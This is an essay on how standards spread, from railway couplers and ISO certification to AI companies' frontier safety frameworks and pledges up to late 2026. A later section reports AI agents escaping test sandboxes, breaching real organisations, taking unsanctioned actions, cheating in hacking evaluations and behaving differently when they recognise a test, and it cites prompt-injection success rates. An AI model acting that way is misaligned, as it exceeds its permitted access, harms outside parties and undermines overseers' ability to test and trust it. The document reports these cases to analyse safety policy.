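ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management, was published in 1996. In 1999 Ford and General Motors told their suppliers to get certified within a few years. This put unusually direct pressure on suppliers, because a parts maker that depended on these two customers could not delay its decision until it knew what the rest of its sector thought.

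By then, certified management systems were an accepted type of standard, with auditors and consultants ready to sell them. Rossman's argument implies that ISO 14001 should have spread fastest at the start. ISO's surveys support this only slightly. They counted about 28,000 ISO 9000 certificates in early 1993, nearly six years after publication, and about 37,000 ISO 14001 certificates at the end of 2001, a little over five years after publication. But ISO 14001 was still adding more certificates each year, about 9,000 in 2000 and about 14,000 in 2001, so experience with ISO 9000 may have shortened the slow early phase without eliminating it.

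### Wide membership, little change

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme spread through trade associations. In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and turned public opinion against the whole industry. The Canadian producers' association launched the programme in 1985, and its American counterpart, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, followed in 1988. The programme's principles and codes of practice covered matters such as pollution, plant safety and transport. The American association made participation a condition of membership, so its members all joined at about the same time. A company that disliked the codes would have had to leave the association while the public was hostile to the industry.

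Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results in 2000 by comparing the toxic emissions that members' plants reported to the government with those of other chemical plants. Members were not improving faster than non-members, and some findings suggested that they were improving more slowly. The association had no outside auditors at the time and did not publicly punish members that ignored the codes. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation of this kind is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions, because companies can benefit from the programme's reputation and leave the expense to others.

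Their comparison shows that the number of participants was a poor guide to emissions. It cannot show what the members would have emitted without the programme, and companies with the worst reputations may have had the most reason to belong. Adoption counts were also a poor guide when railways had defective couplers, but an inspector could find a broken coupler by looking at it. To find out whether a chemical company had changed its management, two researchers needed several years of plant data and considerable statistical analysis.

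Quality circles spread without even a trade association backing them. American managers credited these workers' groups with some of Japan's success in manufacturing. In 1982 a New York Stock Exchange survey found that 44 percent of American companies with more than 500 employees had them. Nearly three-quarters of these programmes had begun after 1980, which implies that the share had almost quadrupled in two years, from about 12 percent.

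By one later count, more than four-fifths of the large companies that had started circles in the early 1980s had dropped them by 1987. Rosenkopf and Abrahamson note that the popular press gave circles a lot of favourable coverage as they spread. Companies could therefore see many adopters but had little clear evidence of the benefits, and the bandwagon model predicts wide adoption under those conditions. The model does not allow companies to abandon a practice, so it cannot explain the collapse.

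The benefits of ISO 9000 were also disputed, but a company that dropped its certificate could lose a customer. A railway that went back to link-and-pin couplers would have broken the law, and few other lines would have taken its cars. Companies that disbanded their quality circles faced no such penalties.

### Standards that stayed small

All of these standards spread widely at some point, which is why people have written so much about them. Rosenkopf and Abrahamson describe a long-standing bias in this research. Scholars have tended to assume that new practices benefit their adopters and eventually reach everyone, so they have mostly studied how fast a practice spreads and seldom how far.

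The bias could badly mislead a forecaster. Suppose 50 standards each reach 10 percent of their sector, after which ten spread to nearly everybody and 40 stall. Historians later write about nine of the successes and three of the failures. A forecaster who relies on their work will see that nine of twelve standards tipped and estimate the chance of tipping at 75 percent, when it was actually 20 percent.

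Social Accountability 8000 (SA8000), a standard for working conditions, stalled. An American non-profit published it in 1997 to cover child labour, working hours, wages and other issues. As with ISO 9000, independent auditors certify individual workplaces. It also appeared at a good time, when campaigners were attacking famous clothing brands over conditions in their suppliers' factories. Yet two decades later only a few thousand workplaces worldwide were certified, a large share of them in Italy.

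Differences in buyer demand help explain the gap between SA8000 and ISO 9000, since the evidence for SA8000 was no weaker. Many large brands wrote their own codes of conduct and sent their own inspectors, so a factory with an SA8000 certificate still had to undergo their inspections. SA8000 could also raise a factory's costs, through higher wages and shorter hours, by more than the paperwork for ISO 9000 did. As a result, one factory's certification did little to make certification more attractive to others. An Italian region could increase certification locally by subsidising it, but there was no chain of customers requiring it from their suppliers to spread it further.

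### What a forecaster could have known at 10 percent

Ten percent adoption is a useful point at which to test a forecast, because the standard has begun to spread but could still succeed or fail. The answers below are judgements made with hindsight, which makes every outcome look more predictable than it was.

| Standard | When it reached 10 percent | Main push after that | Could a forecaster have named the final level? |
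|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic couplers | 1890 | Federal law and shared freight cars | Yes, roughly, but not the date |
| Air brakes on freight cars | About 1890 | Federal law and shared freight cars | Yes, after the Burlington trials |
| ASME boiler code | Within a few years of publication, counting states | State laws and insurers | Probably, in industrial states |
| ISO 9000 and ISO 14001 | Never, among all the world's companies; early in some export industries | Large customers | Only for the suppliers of particular customers |
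| Responsible Care | It passed 10 percent at once | A condition of association membership | Yes for membership, no for emissions |
| Quality circles | About 1980 | Imitation and publicity | No |
| SA8000 | Never, in any large industry worldwide | None of any size | The question never arose |

Adoption figures alone would not have been enough to forecast the spread of automatic couplers, even though this looks like the easiest case. In 1890 a forecaster had only one year of national statistics. By 1893 there were two usable figures, with automatic couplers on 8 percent of freight cars in 1889 and 25 percent in 1893. An S-shaped curve through those points reaches 83 percent in 1901, when the actual share was 98 percent. Adoption was therefore growing quickly before the law took effect, and the law may explain some of the remaining gap. But companies were already buying couplers while Congress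 debated whether to require them, so the prospect of a law influenced the earlier trend too.

Anyone who fits an S-shaped curve also has to assume the level at which it flattens, and growth up to 10 percent gives little basis for that assumption. Quality circles in 1980 were spreading at least as fast as couplers in 1890. The differences between them were outside the adoption figures. In 1890, nearly all passenger cars already had automatic couplers, and the industry had agreed on a standard shape. The unions wanted a law and a government office was about to publish the number of deaths every year, whereas nobody comparable was going to insist on quality circles.

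Weak evidence did not by itself determine how far these standards spread. With evidence that was weak or disputed, ISO 9000 reached half a million organisations, SA8000 reached a few thousand workplaces, and quality circles rose and fell within a decade. Outcomes could vary this much because weak evidence makes the final level of adoption hard to predict, or because that level depends on whether large customers insist, which they did in only one of the three cases. Three cases are too few to distinguish these explanations, especially when each came from a different decade and involved different companies.

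Strong evidence did not directly persuade the companies either. Janney's coupler clearly kept men out of the gap between cars, yet after seventeen years nine-tenths of rolling stock still lacked an automatic coupler, partly because accidents cost the railways little. Aldrich puts the usual cost of a worker's death at perhaps $200 before a 1908 liability law and $2,000 after it. The accident statistics had more effect on Congress than on the companies, because legislators did not have to equip freight cars and answered to voters who worked on the railways.

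In most of these cases, therefore, law, customers and insurers explain the final levels of adoption better than imitation does. A state order sped up civil service reform, federal deadlines completed adoption on freight cars, and insurers were inspecting boilers decades before the ASME code. The evidence for imitation is strongest for quality circles, for the later stage of civil service reform in states that gave no order, and for ISO 9000 certification in countries that competed for the same export markets. Of these, only quality circles were a safety or management practice that spread widely without an outside body requiring it, and they were also the only one that companies abandoned.

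Still, some of the pressure usually came from within the industry. By the mid-1880s, several states had passed railway safety laws that conflicted with one another. According to McDonald, parts of the railway industry joined the states in asking for a federal law, because a single national rule was easier to follow than a different one in each state. A company that has already paid to meet a standard has another reason to want a law, because its rivals would then have to pay too.

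## How AI safety standards have spread since 2023

AI companies adopted frontier safety frameworks much faster than railways adopted automatic couplers. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and eleven other companies had followed by the end of March 2025. But a policy document costs much less than refitting a fleet of freight cars, and governments were asking for frameworks almost from the start. Companies may have been copying one another, or they may all have been responding to governments.

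### Twelve frameworks in eighteen months

OpenAI published its framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish theirs by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The Korean internet company Naver published in June 2024 and the American start-up Magic in July, but then nobody did for six months. In the first half of February 2025, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, the Emirati company G42 and xAI (in draft) published frameworks. The chipmaker Nvidia brought the total to twelve soon afterwards.

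These dates are consistent with the November 2025 update to Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report*, which found that at least twelve companies had frameworks and that over half of those frameworks were announced that year. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the eight Seoul signatories that had fallen short of their commitments. 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and Zhipu (now Z.ai) had published no framework. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

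The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the most recent check, grades nine large developers using evidence up to June 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published frameworks, while Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral had not. A smaller developer may have published one unnoticed, so the best figure for December 2026 is still "at least twelve". Twelve is 60 percent of the twenty Seoul signatories, and the share among the nine developers in the index is 56 percent.

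The total does not include many later revisions. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy alone, including one from February 2026 that loosened some of its promises.

### The European code and the American state laws

The EU's code of practice dates from 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the AI Act. The European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty (*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, adds that they could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

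About 26 companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral, had signed the code by 1 August 2025, the day before the Act's duties for general-purpose models began (Kroet, 2025). Meta had refused two weeks earlier. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the Act (Euronews, 2025). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025).

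The list of full signatories later grew to 28 but had shrunk to 21 by September 2026. Eight small firms had disappeared from it, one company had joined, and no large developer had left. The European Commission gives no reason for the removals. Some of the eight may never have developed a general-purpose model, in which case they had nothing to comply with under the code.

Mistral signed the whole code but has not published a framework. Signatories with the most advanced models must write a framework and show it to the Commission's AI Office, but they do not have to publish it in full, so Mistral may have one that its rivals cannot see. If so, the AI Office would count Mistral as an adopter, but Mistral's adoption would not bring other companies closer to their own thresholds for adopting.

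California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which the governor signed in September 2025, created the first legal duty in the United States to have a framework. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The framework requirement covers only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains in *California's SB 53*. Brookings estimates that the requirement covers five to eight companies, but also states that no existing model has reached the computing threshold. These two claims are hard to reconcile, and outside estimates put several models from 2025 above the threshold.

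New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and Illinois has since passed its own law. All three laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### Four initiatives in ten weeks

In late September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokerage firms. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support within the administration. They planned to launch the authority in late 2026 or early 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, citing The Information).

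On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits companies that train frontier models to internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord creates no legal duties, although Trump called it morally binding (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December, a White House task force gave the companies until 31 December to set up the internal teams and find outside evaluators, and until 31 January 2027 to meet the remaining commitments. LaCasse notes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses these deadlines.

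President Macron hosted the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that ten companies signed, promising shutdown mechanisms and outside testing but no common limits on risk. The ten Dumfries House Principles came out in early December, two months after King Charles invited developers to a meeting in Scotland. Signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. LaCasse describes the principles' legal force as unclear.

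| Company | Seoul commitments | Published framework | EU code | White House accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | One chapter | Yes | No |
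| Meta | Yes | Yes | Refused | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Mistral | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Alibaba | No | No | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | No | No |

Outside this small group, ISO/IEC 42001 certificates would be the natural measure of adoption, but no reliable worldwide total exists, and accredited certification is still new. Large suppliers were among the first to announce theirs, including Amazon Web Services in November 2024 and Anthropic in January 2025, which would fit the customer-driven pattern of ISO 9000. Even with a good count, the final level of adoption would be hard to predict this early, since the spread of ISO 14001 was still accelerating in its sixth year.

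### How advertising passed for contagion

A rise that starts slowly and then accelerates can look like a cascade whatever caused it. The best-known warning concerns tetracycline, the antibiotic Rossman cited as an example of something doctors accepted quickly. In the 1950s, the sociologists James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel recorded when 125 doctors in four Illinois cities first prescribed it, and asked the doctors whom they turned to for advice and friendship. They concluded that the drug had spread from doctor to doctor, and their study became a standard example of social contagion.

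In *Medical Innovation Revisited* (2001), Christophe Van den Bulte and Gary Lilien reanalyzed the original study's data, this time accounting for how heavily drug companies were advertising, and the evidence of contagion disappeared. The same campaign had reached all the doctors at once, so they had adopted at similar times whether or not they influenced one another.

Doctors do sometimes influence one another's decisions to adopt a drug. Raghuram Iyengar, Van den Bulte and Thomas Valente (2011) found such influence for a newer drug, even after accounting for the manufacturer's sales visits to each doctor. The lesson of the tetracycline study is that an analyst has to measure outside pressure to adopt before attributing the remaining adoption to imitation.

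A summit deadline can produce the same illusion. Suppose twenty companies ignore one another, and each has a 2 percent chance of publishing a framework in an ordinary month and a 50 percent chance in the month of a summit. After nine ordinary months, about three companies will have published. About eight more will publish in the tenth month, when the summit takes place. An observer who didn't know about the summit might conclude that the sector had a tipping point at three adopters.

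### Testing the frameworks for imitation

Actual adoption followed a similar pattern. In August 2024, fifteen companies that had signed the Seoul commitments, or would sign them later, had no framework. They had five published frameworks to copy, but none of them had published one by the end of January 2025. Seven published frameworks in February and March 2025. The other eight published none over the next nine months, even with twelve available to copy.

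The lull in adoption after March 2025 doesn't settle whether this was a threshold cascade, because a cascade also stops when every remaining company needs to see more adopters. The six months without new adopters before February 2025 are stronger evidence against one, because in Granovetter's model a cascade that has stalled at five adopters stays there until something outside it changes. Six companies then published frameworks within about two weeks of one another, around the date that the Seoul commitments had set. A delayed response to Google DeepMind, Naver and Magic would not explain this timing, because the months needed to write a framework would differ from company to company.

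All twelve companies with published safety frameworks also signed the Seoul commitments, some of them late. If seeing other companies' frameworks were enough to make a developer publish its own, at least one developer that hadn't signed would probably have done so. This evidence is weaker than the similar comparison between cities that were under a state order to reform their civil service and cities that were not. State governments chose which cities to order, but AI companies decided for themselves whether to sign, and those that did may have been more willing to publish a framework anyway.

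Governments made requests of AI developers from the beginning. The White House (2023) obtained voluntary commitments from seven companies in July 2023 and eight more that September. Before its November 2023 summit, the British government asked leading developers, including OpenAI, to publish their safety policies. OpenAI's framework, the second to appear, therefore followed an official request. Only Anthropic's came before any government had asked for one, and Anthropic had METR's proposal to work from.

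Fewer companies respond when the pressure is weaker. In February 2025, the G7 countries launched a voluntary scheme in which developers answer a long questionnaire about their safety practices. All six developers in the AI Safety Index based in G7 countries had signed the Seoul commitments, but only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had submitted answers to the questionnaire by June 2026. Answering it takes more work than signing a commitment, so the difference may come from the extra work as well as the weaker pressure.

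Some imitation is still likely, because most of the frameworks use capability thresholds and so many companies probably didn't arrive at that design separately. They could have taken it from METR or the Seoul text as easily as from Anthropic. But companies did not copy much of the detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored all twelve and calculated that a company adopting every best practice among its peers would get 54 percent, three times the median score. The practice of having a framework spread quickly, and a rival or a minister can easily check whether a company has one.

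### Did the signatories follow one another?

If every company had a fixed threshold for signing safety pledges, a company that signed a pledge with few adopters would also sign one with more. Google and Microsoft did not follow this pattern. Google signed the White House accord without Microsoft, and six weeks later Microsoft signed the Paris Call without Google. Meta helped create the White House accord but refused to sign the European code when other large developers did.

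This is consistent with Granovetter's view that thresholds depend on the situation. Although the pledges also differ in what they require, the table suggests that a company's decision depended at least as much on who was asking as on how many others had agreed. Anthropic and OpenAI signed everything in the table, but they can't have started a cascade by themselves, because they usually signed on the same day as the rest.

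The White House accord comes closest to a deliberately organised cascade. Stan (2026), in *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, relays reports by Semafor and Politico that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had the idea for it after talking to the Speaker of the House at a state dinner. He discussed it with Nvidia's Jensen Huang and sent round a draft, and Huang then gathered support among the other guests before a lunch at the White House. This could be a threshold effect, in which two companies with low thresholds persuaded four more.

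The guests were about to have lunch with the president, who wanted an agreement, and officials had helped shape the text. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, were at the same lunch and knew that six companies were signing, but their own companies did not sign. Either their thresholds were above six or, more probably, they objected to something that more signatures would not have changed.

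Joint signing makes the two explanations hard to separate even in principle. When companies sign together, each can agree on condition that the others do, and outsiders see only a list of names and a single date. Granovetter proposed inferring thresholds from the order of adoption, but companies that sign together have no such order. Van den Bulte and Lilien could look up how much drug companies had advertised, but there is no public record of ministers' calls to chief executives.

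The clearest copying was between governments, as with boiler rules. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify* that California's SB 53 inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. According to the Future of Life Institute, California and New York define a "critical safety incident" by the same four events. Both give a developer 24 hours to report an incident that puts lives in immediate danger. For other incidents, California allows 15 days and New York 72 hours. New York's legislature passed its bill first, in June 2025, but the governor brought it closer to California's law before it took effect.

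Companies influenced lawmakers too. They wrote frontier safety frameworks voluntarily for two years before California required them, so Anthropic's early adoption may have mattered more by giving legislators a model than by persuading rivals. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the result as coevolution between governments and companies.

The record looks more like companies responding to common causes than like a cascade. Deadlines and official requests explain when companies adopted frameworks, and imitation probably helps explain what the frameworks look like. The evidence does not rule out that companies would have refused those requests if they had expected their rivals to refuse too.

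### What a legal duty does to a threshold

The invented company in the first section faced a cost of 100 and an expected saving of 40, so it waited for others to adopt the standard. If a law made staying out cost it more than 60, the company would adopt even if no other company did. Its threshold would then be zero, though its opinion of the standard would not have changed.

SB 53's fines probably don't do this. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company that has to publish a framework. Breaking the law openly would also bring lawsuits, worried customers and unfriendly regulators, which would probably hurt a large company much more than the fine.

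SB 53 seems to have produced few new adopters, if any. California has issued no list of covered companies, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon are the obvious candidates, and all seven had published frameworks months before the governor signed the bill. The law's main effect is to keep the number of companies with frameworks from falling. Before 2026, a company could have withdrawn its framework, which might have brought the number below other companies' thresholds and started a cascade in reverse. Now a covered company can rewrite its framework but must have one. A developer that the law does not cover, and whose threshold is five other companies, can therefore rely on at least five having frameworks.

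The requirements also led companies to write more. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

Other companies learn less from compulsory adoption than from voluntary adoption. In the first section's example, each voluntary adoption doubled the odds that the standard worked. A company that has to comply will adopt the standard whether or not it works, so the odds stay at 1 to 4 even after seven such companies adopt it. The law does not weaken the other reasons to follow, such as shared test methods and legitimacy.

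The European code is an intermediate case because developers could decline to sign it but still had to comply with the AI Act and prove it some other way. Meta gave up a legal advantage by refusing, so its refusal is evidence that it objected to the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which suggests that it objected more to the terms on copyright or transparency. Signing is weaker evidence of a company's views, because the 26 companies that had signed by the day before the duties began may have approved of the code or just wanted the easier way to show compliance. According to Bertuzzi, the American administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

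More requirements may follow. In November 2026, California announced its next steps on mandatory standards in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If companies expect such rules, some will adopt early to prepare, as railways did while Congress debated couplers. This is easy to mistake for imitation, because companies preparing for the same bill will act at about the same time.

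### Who remains outside

Chinese companies are the largest group of developers without frontier safety frameworks. Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Seoul commitments but had not published a framework by December 2025. Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed the commitments. None of the five is listed as a signatory of the European code, the White House accord or the Paris Call.

Chinese regulations require these companies to remove unlawful AI-generated content, correct their models and report to the authorities. The Future of Life Institute points out that these duties concern information and do not directly address catastrophic risks. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed a separate set of safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance. Here, too, a single organiser brought in many companies at once. Z.ai's chief executive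 has also signed a public call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, so a company without a framework may still be concerned about safety.

Chinese developers may watch one another more than they watch companies in California. If so, they form a separate group with almost no published frameworks, and a thirteenth American or European framework would not bring any of them closer to the threshold at which they would publish their own. The first large Chinese developer to publish a framework could influence the others much more.

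Developers that release their models' weights for anyone to download and run have another reason to hold back from adopting a safety framework. Many frameworks rely on restricting access or watching for misuse, and a developer can do neither once people have downloaded the model. Adopting a framework might therefore mean keeping some models unreleased, a bigger sacrifice than a company with a closed service would face. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, the four developers without published frameworks in the AI Safety Index, all release weights. But Meta, Nvidia and Cohere have also released weights and still published frameworks, so open release makes adoption harder but does not prevent it.

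The absence of these developers also affects the companies that have adopted safety frameworks. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. A developer that holds back a model for safety reasons might therefore, within months, lose its customers to a company with no framework. That risk could make it want more rivals to adopt the stricter parts of a standard before adopting them itself.

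## How weak the evidence for AI safety standards is, and what that does to forecasts

Nobody yet knows how much harm frontier safety frameworks prevent. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, calls their effectiveness uncertain. Most frameworks are recent, companies disclose little about how they apply them, and there are no standardised outside audits. Unlike airlines and nuclear plants, AI developers typically set no numerical limits on risk, so even an auditor with full access would have no figure to check them against. One study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies had fulfilled them unevenly. Outsiders have mostly graded the documents, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* did, which doesn't show whether companies follow them.

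New laws may produce better evidence. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues argue that legislators risk locking in bad rules if they act early and leaving people exposed if they wait. They present California's SB 53 as a partial way out, because it makes companies disclose evidence that later laws can build on. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the American advocacy group ARI, objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. California may therefore collect a good deal of information about what companies say they do before it can tell whether those practices work.

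Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, sees more than most outsiders and has found dozens of vulnerabilities. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to demand access to a model and depends on developers' goodwill. The companies could therefore end the arrangement that produces some of the best outside evidence.

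### Safeguards that testers can attack every day

A filter against misuse is easy to test, because testers can attack it as often as they like. In a prompt injection attack, someone gives a model inputs designed to get around its safeguards. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that such attacks still succeeded about half the time when the attacker had ten tries. If the tries were independent, each would have a 6.7 percent chance of success.

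Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new filter lowers that share from half to 40 percent. With about 390 ten-try attacks on each version, with and without the filter, the developer would have a four-in-five chance of detecting the drop at the usual level of statistical significance. Automated attackers could probably run them all within days.

Some evidence exists, but it is mixed. The success rate of prompt injection has fallen slightly over time. According to the 2026 report, filters on a model's inputs and outputs are among the more effective safeguards. But in February 2026 AISI announced an automated attack that could defeat the best-defended systems. In October it reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models was effective, though further training might undo it.

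Tests of what a model can do are less reliable than tests of a filter, but frameworks rely heavily on them because many safeguards apply only once a model has reached a dangerous level of ability. AISI found in 2026 that giving an AI agent more computing power during a test changes its measured ability. It also found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking skills. Bengio and colleagues add that models have become more likely to recognise a test and behave differently in it. A company could therefore follow its framework exactly and still fail to detect that a model had crossed a threshold.

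These tests also don't measure harm. If a filter blocks 60 percent of attacks, its benefit still depends on how many of the blocked attackers would have done damage and how many switch to another company's model. A developer can measure the block rate on its own, but would struggle to find out the other two numbers.

### Catastrophes too rare to count

The parts of a framework meant to prevent catastrophes have a much worse problem. METR lists twelve developers with published frameworks. Twelve developers over three years give 36 developer-years. If each developer has a yearly risk r of causing a catastrophe, the chance of getting through all 36 without one is (1 − r)³⁶. Setting that chance at 5 percent gives the highest risk that a clean record leaves plausible:

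r = 1 − 0.05^(1/36) ≈ 0.08

With no catastrophe in that time, an observer can be 95 percent confident only that the risk is below about 8 percent a year. Even that overstates the evidence, because most of the twelve developers published their frameworks in 2025. Counting from each publication date to December 2026 gives about 26 developer-years, which raises the upper bound to 11 percent a year.

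Suppose that frameworks halve each developer's yearly risk of catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. Over 36 developer-years, the expected number of catastrophes would fall from 0.36 to 0.18, a difference too small to detect. The chance of a clean record is 70 percent if frameworks do nothing and 83 percent if they halve the risk, so three clean years should move someone who started with even odds only to 1.2 to 1 in favor of the frameworks. A company could learn more from a competitor who frankly shared a private assessment that is right 70 percent of the time, which would move the same odds to 2.3 to 1.

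A single catastrophe would also be weak evidence, since it would move the even odds only to about 0.6 to 1. Researchers would need about 4,700 developer-years with frameworks and as many without to detect the halving as reliably as the filter test detects a better filter. Twelve developers in each group would take about 390 years to accumulate that many. The comparison would also be unfair, because the companies with frameworks include those that build the most capable models, whose risk may be higher to begin with.

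### The incidents of summer 2026

A developer can learn much more from less severe, more common events. Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that models from at least three companies reached the open internet during tests and breached real organisations. OpenAI's models escaped a sandbox (an isolated test environment), broke into another company's servers and took confidential information. In separate incidents, faulty test environments gave Anthropic's and Meta's models access to real systems.

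AISI also had an incident, described in its *Incident Report* (2026). In 10 of 122 runs of a hacking test, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. No model escaped, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. AISI found no resulting harm, although in the most serious case an alert human reviewer prevented it. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed two more cases of its own on the day AISI published the report.

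Every developer could read these disclosures at about the same time. A public incident can therefore change every company's estimate of the profit from a standard at once, whereas a rival's adoption brings in only the companies whose thresholds it reaches. If the estimates of twelve companies follow Rosenkopf and Abrahamson's bell curve, with an average of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.75, then on average 1.1 of them expect a profit, and there is a 32 percent chance that none does. If an incident raises every estimate by 0.5, the average number expecting a profit rises to 3.0 and the chance of having no first adopter falls to 3 percent. An observer who saw three companies adopt in one month might call it a cascade, even though none had followed another.

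The incidents were strong evidence that models need better containment during tests, but it is much harder to tell what they show about frameworks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all had frameworks, so a sceptic could say that these had failed, while a supporter could say that they needed stricter rules for tests. AISI also cautioned that it could not say how likely such behaviour was in other conditions, or when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

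Testers can, however, measure how often an incident happens across repeated runs. Nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 included unsanctioned actions, a rate of about 20 percent. If a new safeguard halved that rate, 200 runs with it and 200 without would probably be enough to detect the difference. More runs might be needed because the runs in AISI's test were not fully independent, as some agents picked up material that others had left behind. AISI reported a test of this kind in September 2026. In simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than the company's earlier models had.

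### What changed after the incidents

AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, and it was resuming most of the paused tests, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). OpenAI planned to watch its most capable unreleased models more closely, aiming to alert safety staff to worrying behaviour within 30 minutes. Irregular, a testing company whose faulty settings had given some of the models internet access, said it was working on new standards with others in the industry.

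Experts drew different lessons. National CIO Review's *Frontier AI Agents Are Testing the Limits of Their Sandboxes* reports that some wanted test environments with no outside connections, and that researchers called for external audits and common testing standards. But stricter isolation can hide what a model can do. Irregular's chief executive was among those who suggested giving certain models controlled internet access to make the tests more realistic. Public information can influence every company at once without leading them all to make the same changes.

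The main new standard is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published in October. It sets out ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents. The agencies advise developers to restrict agents to an approved list of network connections where possible, and to expect agents to find and exploit faulty settings frequently. They also define a near-miss as an event that stopped short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If companies recorded near-misses in the same way and shared the figures, evidence on containment would build up far faster than evidence on catastrophes.

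In Britain, AISI offered in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) to work with companies on practices that could later inform formal standards, but said it did not wish to impose requirements. Both initiatives are voluntary. The American guidance also has no signatories, so a company waiting for six rivals to follow it might never find out that they had. The White House accord, made in September, does have a public list of signatories. The president's invitation may have done as much as the incidents to bring about that accord.

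### Where AI standards fall on the ambiguity scale

In the bandwagon model, ambiguity is the weight, from 0 to 1, that a company gives to others' adoption. Nobody has measured it for an AI developer, so the figures below are rough judgements based on how easily a company can find out for itself whether each part of a standard works.

| Part of a standard | How a company can test it | Likely ambiguity |
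|---|---|---|
| Misuse filters | Attack them repeatedly | About 0.1 |
| Security of the model's weights | Hire people to try to break in | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Containment during tests | Count unsanctioned actions per run | 0.1 to 0.3, probably lower since the incidents |
| Rules for halting development to avert a catastrophe | Hardly at all | 0.5 or more |

A frontier safety framework combines all of these, so the value for a company judging one as a whole might be between 0.3 and 0.5. One reason not to set it higher is that developers know more about their own models than outsiders do.

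The earlier results for the bandwagon model came from sectors of twenty companies, and a sector of twelve behaves differently because fewer adopters can exert pressure. The next table uses the same bell curve of estimates and counts every adopter equally. It assumes that at least one company adopts on its own judgement, as Anthropic did in 2023.

| Ambiguity | Adopters a company expecting a loss of 1 needs to see | Chance that at least six of the twelve adopt |
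|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 6 | 38% |
| 0.3 | 4 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 93% |

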